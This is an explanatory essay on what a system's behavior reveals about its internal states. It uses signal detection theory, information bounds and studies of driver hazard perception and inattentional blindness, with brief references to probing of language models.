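# Inferring what an AI system internally represents from its behavior alone

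## What a response can show about an internal state

Researchers in psychology, biology and AI try to infer what a person, an animal or a machine has detected, often from its behavior alone. They are inferring a latent state, an internal condition that nobody can observe directly. The problem is pressing when there is a hazard, because a system that fails to respond may have missed the danger or may have registered it and done nothing, and the two look alike from outside.

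Suppose a roadside alarm monitors traffic through a camera and stays silent when a child steps out from behind a parked van. Glare on the lens may have hidden the child. The alarm may have detected a moving shape but not classified it as dangerous. Or it may have classified the shape as dangerous but made no sound, because someone had raised the threshold after noise complaints or because the speaker was broken. These failures would need different repairs, but they all produce the same silence.

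We cannot tell which of these explanations is right from one case in which the alarm stays silent. Its responses to many hazards and safe scenes can provide better evidence, but how much better depends on what we want to claim about the alarm's internal state.

### Carrying information, using it, being aware of it

The weakest claim is that some state inside the alarm carries information about the child. A state carries information about something when the two are statistically related, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the stock examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. This condition is very easy to meet. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues sort the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use the word "representation".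 In the loosest sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited that person is.

In the stricter sense, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses to produce its behavior, and that can be wrong about that thing. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) takes these three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and works out how to test for them inside language models. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

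Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a child who sees two shapes and then two faces, and has to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. Suppose the child compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. An intermediate state then stands for "those two faces have the same expression". This state varies with the faces, so it carries information about them, and the child uses it, since the final answer depends on it. If an experimenter flipped the state while both faces were smiling, the child would answer wrongly, which is what it means to misrepresent the faces.

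The condition about error is the contested one. Harding keeps it because a system's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and misrepresentation explains them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so need not appear in a test for whether a state is a representation. The hazard alarm gives a practical reason to side with Harding. Suppose a state in the alarm switches on for children and also for plastic bags blowing across the road. We could say that it represents children and is mistaken about bags, or that it represents "child or bag" and is never mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after Jerry Fodor's work, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) counts it among the problems that any theory of representation must face. The usual solution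 appeals to function and holds that a state represents what it is supposed to indicate. In animals, evolution supplies the function. Whether learning or design can supply it for an artificial system is an open question, but without some such standard we cannot call any alarm false.

A second, stronger claim about the alarm is that it uses the information as information about a hazard. If the child's bright coat makes the camera shorten its exposure, the alarm has used information about the child, but not as information about danger. The most direct way to show that a system uses a state at all is to change the state and watch the behavior. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Two teams found internal activity that corresponds to the position on the board. When they altered that activity,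 the model's predicted moves changed in a systematic and predictable way.

The strongest claim is that the system is aware of the hazard, meaning that it has some experience of it. Evidence for the weaker claims does not establish this one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that an internal feature can influence behavior without producing any experience, and that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character or to the user. The same holds for representations of danger. A smoke detector, for example, has a hit rate, a false-alarm rate and a measurable sensitivity, but hardly anyone thinks it is aware of fire.

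### Signal detection theory

An alarm's hit rate depends on both how well it distinguishes hazards from safe scenes and how readily it sounds. Signal detection theory is the standard method for separating the two.

Signal detection theory came out of work on radar, where an operator has to pick a few meaningful echoes out of random noise. Acoustics Today (2021) traces it to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors. Their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner brought the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on the physical stimulus. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied them to people watching for light signals against a uniform light background. The idea that a sensation is a noisy measurement is older, and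 the entry on the theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits it to Gustav Fechner, who published in 1860.

Suppose the alarm assigns each scene a single number, which is higher the more dangerous the scene looks. The number is noisy, so over many safe scenes it forms a bell curve around some average, and over many hazards it forms one around a higher average. The two curves overlap because a bag in the wind sometimes gets a higher number than a child half hidden by a van. The alarm sounds whenever the number exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Sounding for a hazard is a hit, and sounding for a safe scene is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of the hazard curve above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of the safe curve above it. Moving the criterion raises or lowers both rates together, so H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap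 less.

The formulas follow in a few lines. Measure everything in standard deviations, put the average safe scene at 0 and the average hazard at d′ ("d-prime"), and let k be the position of the criterion. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Then F = Φ(−k) and H = Φ(d′ − k). Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that it turns a share back into a position on the curve. This gives z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k, and subtracting one from the other leaves

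d′ = z(H) − z(F).

This is sensitivity, the distance between the two curves. It is 0 when the curves coincide and the alarm cannot tell hazards from safe scenes. For the criterion, the natural reference point is the place halfway between the curves, at d′/2. The distance of the criterion from that point is c = k − d′/2, which works out as

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means a bias against reporting a signal, and a negative c means a bias toward reporting one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give both formulas and warn that some authors omit the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

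Now compare two alarms, each tested on 100 hazards and 100 safe scenes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards flagged | 84 | 50 |
| Safe scenes flagged | 16 | 2 |
| Scenes judged correctly | 84% | 74% |
| z(H) | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| z(F) | −0.99 | −2.05 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | 1.03 |

System B's evidence separates hazards from safe scenes at least as well as System A's does, even though System B misses 50 hazards where System A misses 16 and judges a smaller share of scenes correctly. The difference is that System B requires about one standard deviation more evidence before it sounds an alarm. If its criterion were moved to the halfway point, it would flag about 85 hazards and 15 safe scenes, which matches System A's record to within a scene or so. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through the reverse case, a lower criterion, with two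 people who try to recognize faces. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, the other has 98% and 50%, and both have a d′ of 2.

The test needs the safe scenes. Someone who answers "yes, I saw that face" to all 25 faces from an earlier list may have a superb memory or may be an amnesic who answers yes to everything, and more faces from the same list would not show which. A test made up only of hazards has the same defect, and the encyclopedia describes tests of this kind as surprisingly common.

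Confusing sensitivity with criterion can lead to the wrong remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually comes from a change in criterion, and that remedies aimed at the criterion have worked, though they would have failed if sensitivity had been declining. They also discuss an old finding that people need a stronger stimulus to report a swear word than a neutral one. People may perceive both equally well but wait until they are surer before reporting a swear word, because reporting one wrongly is embarrassing. The Freudian explanation is instead that the mind protects itself by perceiving swear words less well.

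If the silent alarm classified the child as dangerous but did not sound because its threshold was high, its record over many scenes should resemble System B's, with few hits, very few false alarms and a fairly high d′. If it sensed nothing, or sensed a shape but did not recognize the danger, the two curves would almost coincide and d′ would be near 0. So d′ can distinguish a high threshold from a failure to detect danger, but it cannot show whether the alarm sensed nothing or sensed the child and did not classify it as dangerous. Separating those two cases requires asking a different question, such as whether anything in the scene is moving, and calculating a separate d′ for the answers.

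The method fails when the alarm's speaker is broken, because H and F are both 0 and z(0) is minus infinity, so d′ is undefined. Stanislaw and Todorov report that most researchers then set d′ to 0. By that convention, a mute alarm that recognized every hazard would get the same score as an alarm with no camera.

Even with usable hit and false-alarm rates, d′ is reliable only if the evidence for hazards and the evidence for safe scenes are both normally distributed with the same spread. Suppose the standard deviation for hazards is 1.5 times that for safe scenes, and the averages are two safe-scene standard deviations apart. The formula then gives a d′ of 1.67 when the alarm's criterion is 1.00 safe-scene standard deviations above the safe average, and 2.02 when it is 2.05 above, although the evidence is the same. Detecting unequal spreads takes more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates.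 If the system grades its confidence, each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion, and the pattern of hits and false alarms across the steps shows whether the spreads are equal.

System B's d′ is based on only two false alarms. It would have been 2.33 with one and 1.88 with three. Reluctant systems produce few false alarms almost by definition, so the correction is least reliable where it matters most. A high c also doesn't show whether the reluctance arises in how the scene appears to the system or in how the system chooses to answer, a distinction that causes trouble in tests of drivers.

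### Forced choice

An experimenter can also make the criterion matter less by showing the alarm two scenes, one with a hazard and one without, and requiring it to pick the dangerous one. The alarm only has to pick the scene with the higher number, so the cutoff plays no part.

The theory predicts how often it will be right. The number for the hazard comes from a curve centered on d′, and the number for the safe scene from a curve centered on 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two independent draws has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The alarm chooses correctly whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

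Φ(d′/√2).

System A should pick the hazard out of a pair 92.0% of the time, and System B 92.7%, even though System B stays silent on half of all hazards. If System B scored only 75% on this test, that would be evidence against the d′ computed from its yes/no record, and unequal spreads would be an obvious possible explanation.

Forced choice reduces the effect of the criterion but does not remove every bias. The formula holds if the system does not favor one position in advance. An alarm that favors the left-hand scene, or a person who tends to answer "the second one", will score below what the evidence allows, which is why experimenters shuffle the positions. It also matters what the system chooses between. A test that shows one scene and requires the answer "dangerous" or "safe" is still a yes/no test, because the system has to decide how much evidence is enough for "dangerous". The encyclopedia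 makes the same point about asking whether a face is "old" or "new".

A system can also correctly pick the more dangerous of two scenes without having classified either as dangerous, just as a person can pick the heavier of two feathers without thinking that either is heavy. A correct forced choice is good evidence that the system took in the relevant information, but weaker evidence that it would ever treat that information as a reason to act.

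### The least a system must know

Responses also support a conclusion that does not depend on bell curves. By the data-processing inequality, information about a scene cannot increase as it passes from one stage of processing to the next, and Baker and colleagues note that some is generally lost. If the camera feeds a classifier and the classifier feeds the speaker, then the classifier's state must contain at least as much information about the scene as the sound does, and so must the camera's.

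The amount is easy to compute. Half of the 200 test scenes contain a hazard, so before the alarm responds an observer faces one full bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. When System A sounds, the chance of a hazard is 84%, and when it stays silent the chance is 16%. Either way the uncertainty that remains is

−0.84 log₂ 0.84 − 0.16 log₂ 0.16 ≈ 0.63 bits.

The response therefore removes about 0.37 bits of uncertainty about whether the scene contains a hazard, so every stage the signal passed through must carry at least that much information about the hazard's presence. If the alarm has two parallel channels, they must carry at least 0.37 bits together, but either one alone may carry less. The same argument applies to a system that chooses wrongly more often than chance, because reliable errors are also informative. Some language models make such errors on multiple-choice tests.

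The information in a system's responses is only a lower bound on the information inside the system. System B's responses carry only about 0.26 bits, although its evidence is slightly better than System A's, because its high criterion groups half of the hazards with the safe scenes. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the evidence inside either system carries roughly half a bit, and answering only yes or no discards the rest. An alarm that never sounds gives a lower bound of zero, which is compatible with any internal state. Responses don't set an upper bound either. An engineer could add a memory that stores every frame of video but that the alarm never uses, and no output would change. Two systems can therefore give the same outputs for every input and still differ inside. This problem is also acute when researchers try to recover a system's inner model from its choices.

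The floor is also easy to meet, because information about the child is already present on the camera chip before any processing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the same inequality, and what it calls a very mild assumption, to show that the internal states of models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Later stages gain no information, but they can put it in a more usable format. Baker and colleagues give the example of the eye, where the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but not in a form that a simple read-out could extract. A good score on a hazard test therefore establishes that every stage carried the information, but not at which stage, if any, the system had a representation of a hazard.

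### Cues that accompany hazards

System A's responses depend on the scenes, so something in the scenes must determine when it sounds, but that something may have little to do with danger. Suppose that the film crew shot 84 of the 100 hazard scenes at dusk, and only 16 of the 100 safe ones. A light meter wired to a buzzer would then flag 84 hazards and 16 safe scenes. Its d′ would be 1.99, its c would be 0, and its responses would carry 0.37 bits about the presence of a hazard. These figures would be correct, because darkness is informative about hazards within that set of scenes. In a set where half of the hazards and half of the safe scenes fall at dusk, the same device would have a d′ of 0.

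Looking inside the system does not solve this problem. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay for researchers who study the internals of AI models, distinguishes a representation's vehicle (the activity inside the model that does the representing) from its content (the thing in the world it represents). Researchers can find a vehicle without knowing its content. The essay gives the example of a vision model that may represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

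Neuroscientists have argued over a case like this for decades. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, recounts how researchers found a region of the human brain that responds more strongly to faces than to other objects, and named it the fusiform face area. Others then showed that it also responds when car experts look at cars and when bird-watchers look at birds. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so ordinary tests don't separate a response to faces from a response to things the viewer is expert at. Statistical models can estimate how much each of several correlated features contributes on its own, but only for the features that researchers thought to include. Poldrack concedes that it is always possible that the true explanation is a correlated feature nobody included.

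The most helpful test deliberately separates the cue from the hazard, by presenting hazards at noon and empty roads at dusk. Experiments on frogs show how much this approach can reveal from behavior alone. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which researchers replaced worms with cardboard cutouts that shared only their general shape and movement, and the frogs hunted the cutouts in the same way. The natural inference is that prey capture in frogs uses only features that worms and cutouts share. If the frogs had ignored the cutouts, that would have been some evidence that they use features the cardboard lacks. Baker and colleagues caution, and the same applies to staged hazards, that an animal confronted with something so unnatural may use different internal mechanisms from the ones it uses in a pond.

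## Drivers tested on spotting road hazards

A hazard perception test has been part of the UK driving test since 2002. Candidates for a car license watch 14 clips of everyday road scenes, filmed from the driver's seat, and click a mouse when they see a hazard start to develop. *Hazard perception test*, the official guidance, defines a developing hazard as something that would make the driver take action, such as changing speed or direction. For example, a parked car becomes a developing hazard when its indicator flashes and it starts to move away. Each hazard is worth up to five points, and an earlier click earns more. One clip contains two hazards, so the maximum score is 75. *Pass mark and test result* gives the pass mark as 44.

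Candidates lose no points for wrong clicks, though anyone who clicks continuously or in a pattern scores zero. Every clip contains at least one developing hazard. False alarms therefore barely affect the score, and it cannot separate a candidate's sensitivity to hazards from their criterion for clicking. A licensing authority need not separate them, because a test can keep unsafe drivers off the road without showing why they respond late. Ventsislavova reports in *Evaluating Hazard Perception and Prediction Across Different Countries* that collisions other than low-speed ones fell significantly after the UK introduced the test.

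### Why a late click is ambiguous

Suppose a driver watching a pedestrian walk toward the curb gathers evidence of danger at a steady r units per second and clicks when the total reaches k units. The click comes after k/r seconds. A driver with r = 1 and k = 1 clicks after one second. A driver who gathers evidence half as fast clicks after two seconds, and so does one who gathers it at the original rate but waits for twice as much, although only the driver with the lower r is worse at reading the road.

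Even highly skilled drivers can have a high k. Ventsislavova and Crundall point out in *The hazard prediction test* that expert drivers may click late, or not at all, because they believe they could easily handle the situation.

A click counts only if it falls within the scoring window, which runs from the hazard's onset to its end, and researchers have no clear guidelines for setting either moment. An excellent driver who notices the pedestrian glancing over her shoulder may click just before the window opens, which counts as a miss. A click inside the window may also be a response to something else in the scene.

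### Sensitivity or threshold

Novices usually click later than experienced drivers, and Wallis and Horswill (2007) tested two explanations. In the sensitivity model, novices are worse at telling more dangerous situations from less dangerous ones. In the threshold model, they need more danger before they respond. The study compared experienced drivers with two groups of novices, one trained in hazard perception.

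Because some traffic scenes are only partly hazardous, the researchers also used a "fuzzy" version of signal detection theory, in which expert ratings set each scene's degree of hazard. If experts rate a scene as 60% hazardous and a driver's response amounts to 80% "yes", the scene counts as 0.6 of a hit, 0.2 of a false alarm and 0.2 of a correct rejection. If the response is 40% "yes", it counts as 0.4 of a hit, 0.2 of a miss and 0.4 of a correct rejection. Adding up these fractions over many scenes gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, from which d′ and the criterion are calculated as usual.

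The data favored the threshold model. *What happens when drivers face hazards on the road?* (Ventsislavova, Gugliotta and colleagues, 2016) reports that sensitivity did not differ between experienced drivers and novices, or between trained and untrained novices. Untrained novices had a stricter criterion in the hazard perception test than the other two groups. Within each group, drivers with a stricter criterion responded later, while sensitivity was unrelated to response speed.

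Romero Medina (2016), in *Late detection of hazards in traffic*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The participants, mostly university students, first watched videos of real traffic and pressed the space bar when they thought there was a risk of hitting the vehicle ahead. They then watched fragments of the same scenes and, after each fragment ended, answered yes or no to whether the risk had started, so speed didn't matter. The slowest and fastest responders from the first task had very similar sensitivity in the second, but the slowest said "yes" less often. Because the study compared slow and fast responders rather than novices and experienced drivers, it supports the threshold model as an explanation of late responses, but only indirectly as an explanation of the effects of inexperience.

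A Chinese study, *Effects of Driving Experience and Hazard Types on Hazard Detection*, also attributed slow responses to strict criteria rather than low sensitivity. However, drivers with higher sensitivity did respond sooner to hazards that stayed in view throughout, but not to hazards that were hidden part of the time.

Ventsislavova and colleagues tried to replicate the threshold result and found the opposite. They showed 143 people in Spain clips that stopped just before a possible hazard, and asked whether they had seen any hazard at the moment of the cut. In the hazardous clips, the driver of the filming car went on to brake or swerve. In the "quasi-hazardous" clips, the situation looked as if it might turn dangerous, but the driver carried on as before. Some participants were offenders taking a compulsory course after losing all the points on their licenses. The hit and false-alarm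 rates below come from their paper, and d′ and c are calculated from those rates using the formulas given earlier.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, non-offenders | 86% | 19% | 1.96 | −0.10 |
| Experienced, offenders | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | −0.18 |
| Novices, non-offenders | 64% | 47% | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| Novices, offenders | 56% | 52% | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The groups differ greatly in sensitivity but hardly at all in criterion. Ventsislavova and colleagues measured the criterion with a different index, β, which is a poor choice here because it stays close to 1 whenever d′ is close to 0, however reluctant the drivers are. The values of c do not have this problem and support the same conclusion.

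There are other reasons for caution. Ventsislavova and colleagues dropped four unreliable clips, which left only five quasi-hazardous ones, so each driver's false-alarm rate rests on five answers. Their "novices" had held a license for up to eight years, whereas Ventsislavova and Crundall counted drivers as experienced after one year. More importantly, the clips ended before the hazard developed, so drivers had to foresee which situations would turn dangerous and which similar-looking ones would not. Novices may be poor at foreseeing hazards but quite good at recognizing them once they are under way, in which case both results could be right.

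### Where novices look

Eye tracking can show how much of a driver's delay comes before they look at a hazard and how much comes after. In *The development of hazard perception*, Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2009) showed 90 photographs of traffic, for two seconds each, to 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers. The drivers pressed a key whenever they would have braked or slowed down, while an eye tracker recorded when they first looked at the hazard. The two groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked. The experienced drivers were faster overall because they pressed the key sooner after that first look.

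This rules out one simple explanation for the delay in responding to these photographs, that novices don't know where to look. The threshold model also looks somewhat less likely, because both groups pressed the key about equally often, for roughly 90% of the scenes that driving instructors had put in the most urgent category, 45% of the middle category and 15% of the least urgent. The danger in a photograph does not grow, so a driver with a higher threshold should press less often, not just later, while a driver who needs longer to reach the same judgment will press just as often but later. In a video these two drivers would be hard to tell apart, because the danger increases while they are deciding.

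*Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* (Sun and Hua, 2019) cites other studies in which novices looked at hazards about as early as experienced drivers but responded later. In an experiment with animated traffic scenes, however, experienced drivers looked at more of the hazards than learners did, and looked at them sooner. Photographs may understate the advantage of experience, because a hazard already in the picture does not have to be anticipated.

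### "What happens next?"

In the hazard prediction test, the video cuts to a black screen just as a hazard begins to develop, and the driver answers the question "What happens next?" The test does not use response times. In one clip, a car ahead overshoots a red light, and its reversing lights come on as other traffic starts to cross. The right answer is that the car will back toward the viewer. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in 2009, it distinguished novices from experienced drivers only when the screen went black, because a frozen last frame gave novices time to search for clues.

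In the version with four possible continuations, the driver must choose one and does not have to judge the danger, so a reluctance to call things dangerous should not lower the score.

Ventsislavova and Crundall compared this version with one in which drivers typed their own answers. In the free-answer experiment, 61 people watched 15 clips. Experienced drivers predicted 54.9% of the hazards correctly and inexperienced drivers 45.6%. The timing of the cut made a much larger difference. When the clip ran until a few frames of the hazard were visible, drivers were right 72.3% of the time. Cutting it about 0.6 seconds earlier reduced this to 50.7%, and cutting it about 1.2 seconds earlier reduced it to 28.6%. The earliest cut left drivers with few clues, and the two groups' scores appeared to converge, although the study was too small to confirm that.

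For the multiple-choice experiment, Ventsislavova and Crundall kept the latest cut and took the wrong options from the most common wrong answers in the first experiment, to make them plausible. Another 51 people took this test. Learners scored 71.7%, novices 79.3%, drivers with less than six years' experience 88.9% and those with more 89.5%.

They then matched 20 people from each experiment for experience and mileage. Experienced drivers scored 82.3% and novices 69.7% across the two formats, and neither format separated the groups better. Scores were slightly higher with multiple choice, but the difference narrowly missed significance. Guessing could produce a similar difference, since someone who knows the answer for 72% of clips and guesses at random on the rest would score 79%.

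Ventsislavova and others (2019) provide the best evidence that the prediction test removes the criterion. They compared drivers in China, Spain and the UK, using the same clips, filmed in all three countries, for both tests. In the hazard perception test, which 153 people took, the Chinese drivers were the slowest to respond, clicked least often and rated the clips as least hazardous. The UK drivers were the fastest and most accurate. The test did not distinguish experienced drivers from novices in any country, including the UK. When a new group of 153 people took the prediction test, experienced drivers did better than novices in all three countries, and the differences between the countries disappeared. The Chinese drivers still gave the lowest hazard ratings.

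Ventsislavova concludes that the Chinese drivers understood the scenes as well as the others did but had a higher threshold for reporting a hazard, probably because they meet so many. This fits the results well, since a general failure to follow the traffic should have lowered their prediction scores too. A higher threshold may not fully explain the results for Malaysian drivers, who were slower than UK drivers in a hazard perception test and also predicted fewer hazards in a later study. A study of Israeli drivers gives more direct support, because it found that sensitivity to hazards, but not the threshold for reporting them, predicted scores on the prediction test.

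Removing the criterion has a drawback, because predicting a hazard is a different skill from detecting one. A driver may fail to predict that a pedestrian will step out from behind a parked truck, yet see him as soon as he does. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, gave both kinds of test to 101 drivers. Drivers with higher prediction scores tended to respond faster in the hazard perception test, but the correlation was only −0.32, so the two measures share about a tenth of their variance.

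The prediction test also doesn't measure whether drivers judge a situation to be dangerous or decide to act on it. The Spanish offenders were worse than non-offenders at saying whether there was a hazard, but not significantly worse at saying what it was, where it was and what would happen next. (The second difference only just missed significance, at p = 0.051.) Ventsislavova and colleagues suggest that offenders may answer "no" on impulse and realize what they saw only when further questions make them think about it. A driver could therefore score well on the prediction test and still not brake for a hazard they saw coming.

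### What a strict criterion leaves open

Wallis and Horswill framed the threshold model to include both novices who need more danger before they notice that a situation is hazardous and novices who need more before they are willing to call it hazardous. The first group has a perceptual bias, a shift in how things appear, and the second has a response bias, a shift in how people choose to answer. Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, show that perceptual effects can appear in the criterion as well as in d′, so the criterion does not measure only the willingness to respond.

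Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outward and shorter if they point inward. Suppose an observer has to say whether a line is long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Perceived length varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observer says "long" whenever the line looks longer than 6 cm. Without tails, the hit rate is Φ(1/1.2), or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Now add outward tails that make every line look 0.8 cm longer. The long line looks 7.8 cm on average and the short one 5.8 cm, so

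H = Φ((7.8 − 6)/1.2) = 93%,  F = Φ((5.8 − 6)/1.2) = 43%.

Compare an observer who sees the lines correctly but has decided to say "long" for anything above 5.2 cm:

H = Φ((7 − 5.2)/1.2) = 93%,  F = Φ((5 − 5.2)/1.2) = 43%.

In both cases d′ stays at 1.67 and c moves from 0 to −0.67, because hits and false alarms depend only on the distance between each curve and the cutoff. Moving both curves up therefore has the same effect as moving the cutoff down by the same amount. Witt and colleagues simulated ten observers, with 1,000 trials each, and found that the illusion changed c but not d′. When they simulated a response bias instead, they got similar values. More trials would not distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same data.

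A change in c can be attributed to the decision if a perceptual bias would shift only the signal curve, and so change d′. This may be the case when some trials contain no signal at all. Road scenes seldom meet this condition, because a clip without a hazard still contains cars, cyclists and pedestrians. If traffic in general looks less dangerous to a driver, both curves shift together. A strict criterion among novices, or among Chinese drivers, could therefore mean either that the scenes look less dangerous to them or that they need to see more danger before they report a hazard.

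An obvious remedy is to ask drivers how dangerous the scenes look, but the results conflict. Wallis and Horswill's untrained novices were more conservative in the hazard perception test but not when they rated hazards, which suggests that the traffic did not simply look safer to them. Sun and Hua's novices rated hazards as less risky than experienced drivers did, but those ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in response times to partly hidden hazards and did not significantly predict response times to visible ones. In Ventsislavova and Crundall's multiple-choice experiment, the learners gave the highest ratings of any group. Ratings are also responses, so a person can be reluctant to give a high one, just as they can be reluctant to click a mouse.

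Laboratory researchers have had more success with simpler stimuli. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) asked people either to judge whether a line was longer or shorter than a reference line, or to reproduce its length. Participants learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. The Müller-Lyer illusion, penalties for one kind of error, and making one kind of line more common all substantially biased the judgments, with standardized effect sizes of 0.67, 1.08 and 0.79 respectively. In the reproductions, the illusion had an effect of 1.29, but the penalties and line frequencies had almost none (−0.12 and 0.15), so they had changed what people said without changing how long the lines looked.

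Reproductions can also be biased. In *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, a later study of faint striped patches, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues (2026) found that penalties and frequencies did affect reproductions when participants also had to say, in the same session, whether a patch was present. Participants seem to have first decided "present" or "absent" and then reproduced nothing if they decided "absent". The effect went away when the experimenters removed the detection task. The same could happen to drivers who have to say whether there is a hazard and also describe how the scene looked.

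Two other proposed methods use response times and confidence. The first fits a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary, and treats a bias in the rate of accumulation as perceptual and a bias in the starting point as decisional. The second looks at which stimuli leave people least confident, on the theory that only a perceptual bias changes which stimuli those are. In *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, Chen and Rahnev tested both methods with a task that hardly depended on perception. People saw a number, such as 138, and guessed which of two overlapping distributions it came from. Telling them that one distribution was more likely, or paid better, biased the rate of accumulation and shifted the point of lowest confidence, so both supposed signs of a perceptual bias appeared without one.

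Another method is to switch which answer goes with which percept. A decisional bias, meaning a preference for one answer regardless of what is perceived, should stay with the answer, whereas a sensory bias should stay with the percept. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* used this method in a simple visual task and reported sensory biases in 30 of 32 participants and decisional biases in 15. In a driving test, people would click for safe scenes in half of the trials. This would reveal a reluctance to click, but not a reluctance to call something dangerous, which would persist whichever response meant danger.

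Chen and Rahnev also discuss an approach based on timing. Information that arrives after the stimulus is gone can influence only the decision, so if a cue has the same effect whether it comes before or after the stimulus, the effect is probably not perceptual. An experimenter could use this to study how penalties for missed hazards affect drivers, by announcing the penalty after the clip. The approach cannot answer the question about novices, because an experimenter cannot withhold driving experience until the clip ends. Drivers also could not reproduce danger by turning a mouse wheel, as they could length or contrast, because danger is not a single visible quantity.

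## People and monkeys that respond to what they report not seeing

People who say they didn't see an object can often answer questions about it more accurately than they could by guessing. Psychologists have found this in healthy people who were busy with another task and in patients with damage to the visual part of the brain. Physiologists have found something similar in monkeys with the same damage. Researchers disagree about whether these subjects had some experience of the object and failed to report it, or responded to it without experiencing it.

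### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to report a plainly visible object while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes between basketball players, and about half fail to report a woman in a gorilla suit who walks through the game. The usual interpretation is that they don't see her at all, and many researchers have concluded from this that awareness requires attention.

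The evidence for that interpretation is people's answers to a yes/no question that the experimenter asks afterwards, such as "Did you notice anything unusual?" Someone who glimpsed the gorilla might still say no because they doubt what they saw, or fear that a "yes" would suggest they had neglected the counting.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. Each person could contribute only one critical trial, because after one surprise people start to expect another. In Experiment 1, participants saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers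 then told participants there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said they noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% chose the correct side (d′ = 0.51).

That result shows that the deniers as a group had some information about the line, but not why they said no. To measure their reluctance, the researchers needed a false-alarm rate, so in later experiments they asked the same question of people who had seen no added object. Experiment 5 was the largest, with 10,830 participants in the analysis. They counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of the display, and for most of them an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds. When the shape appeared, 71.0% said they had noticed something, and when it did not, 7.2% said so anyway. Therefore

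d′ = 0.55 − (−1.46) = 2.01 and c = −½(0.55 − 1.46) = 0.45.

On these figures, people were reluctant to say yes. With a neutral criterion, the share who missed the shape would have fallen from 29% to about 16%, but false alarms would have risen to the same level.

But the estimate of reluctance depends on the bell-curve model. The same two rates would arise if 69% of people saw the shape clearly and the other 31% saw nothing, with 7% of this second group saying yes anyway. In that case, nobody who saw the shape would be reluctant to say so. The deniers' answers to the follow-up questions count against this all-or-nothing account, because people who saw nothing should be at chance. In Experiment 5, the deniers had a d′ of 0.12 for the shape's color and 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle, and they were not reliably above chance on which side it had appeared. Those d′ values correspond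 to about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no preference between the answers. With 2,339 deniers, these effects are statistically reliable but small. The circle-or-triangle result would be the same if about one denier in eleven had seen which it was and the rest had guessed.

People can also answer correctly by reasoning about what they would have noticed. In Experiment 4, where the added shape was black or white, the deniers did much better on color, with a d′ of 0.82. But participants were counting either the black or the white squares, and they missed 87% of added shapes in the color they were ignoring, compared with 29% in the color they were counting. Someone who had counted the white squares and noticed nothing could sensibly guess that the extra shape was black. Nartker and colleagues suspected this and used orange and green in Experiment 5 to remove the clue.

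In Experiment 3, people also said how confident they were in their answer. Even the 204 deniers who were "highly confident" that they had noticed nothing could locate the line better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34, or about 60% correct. This is evidence that the effect does not come only from people who said no because they were unsure. But the 601 deniers with the next level of confidence had a d′ of only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from chance. This is odd because, if traces of the line made people less sure of their denial, the most confident deniers should have done worst. The difference between the two groups may be noise, but if so, the estimate for the most confident deniers is not very reliable either.

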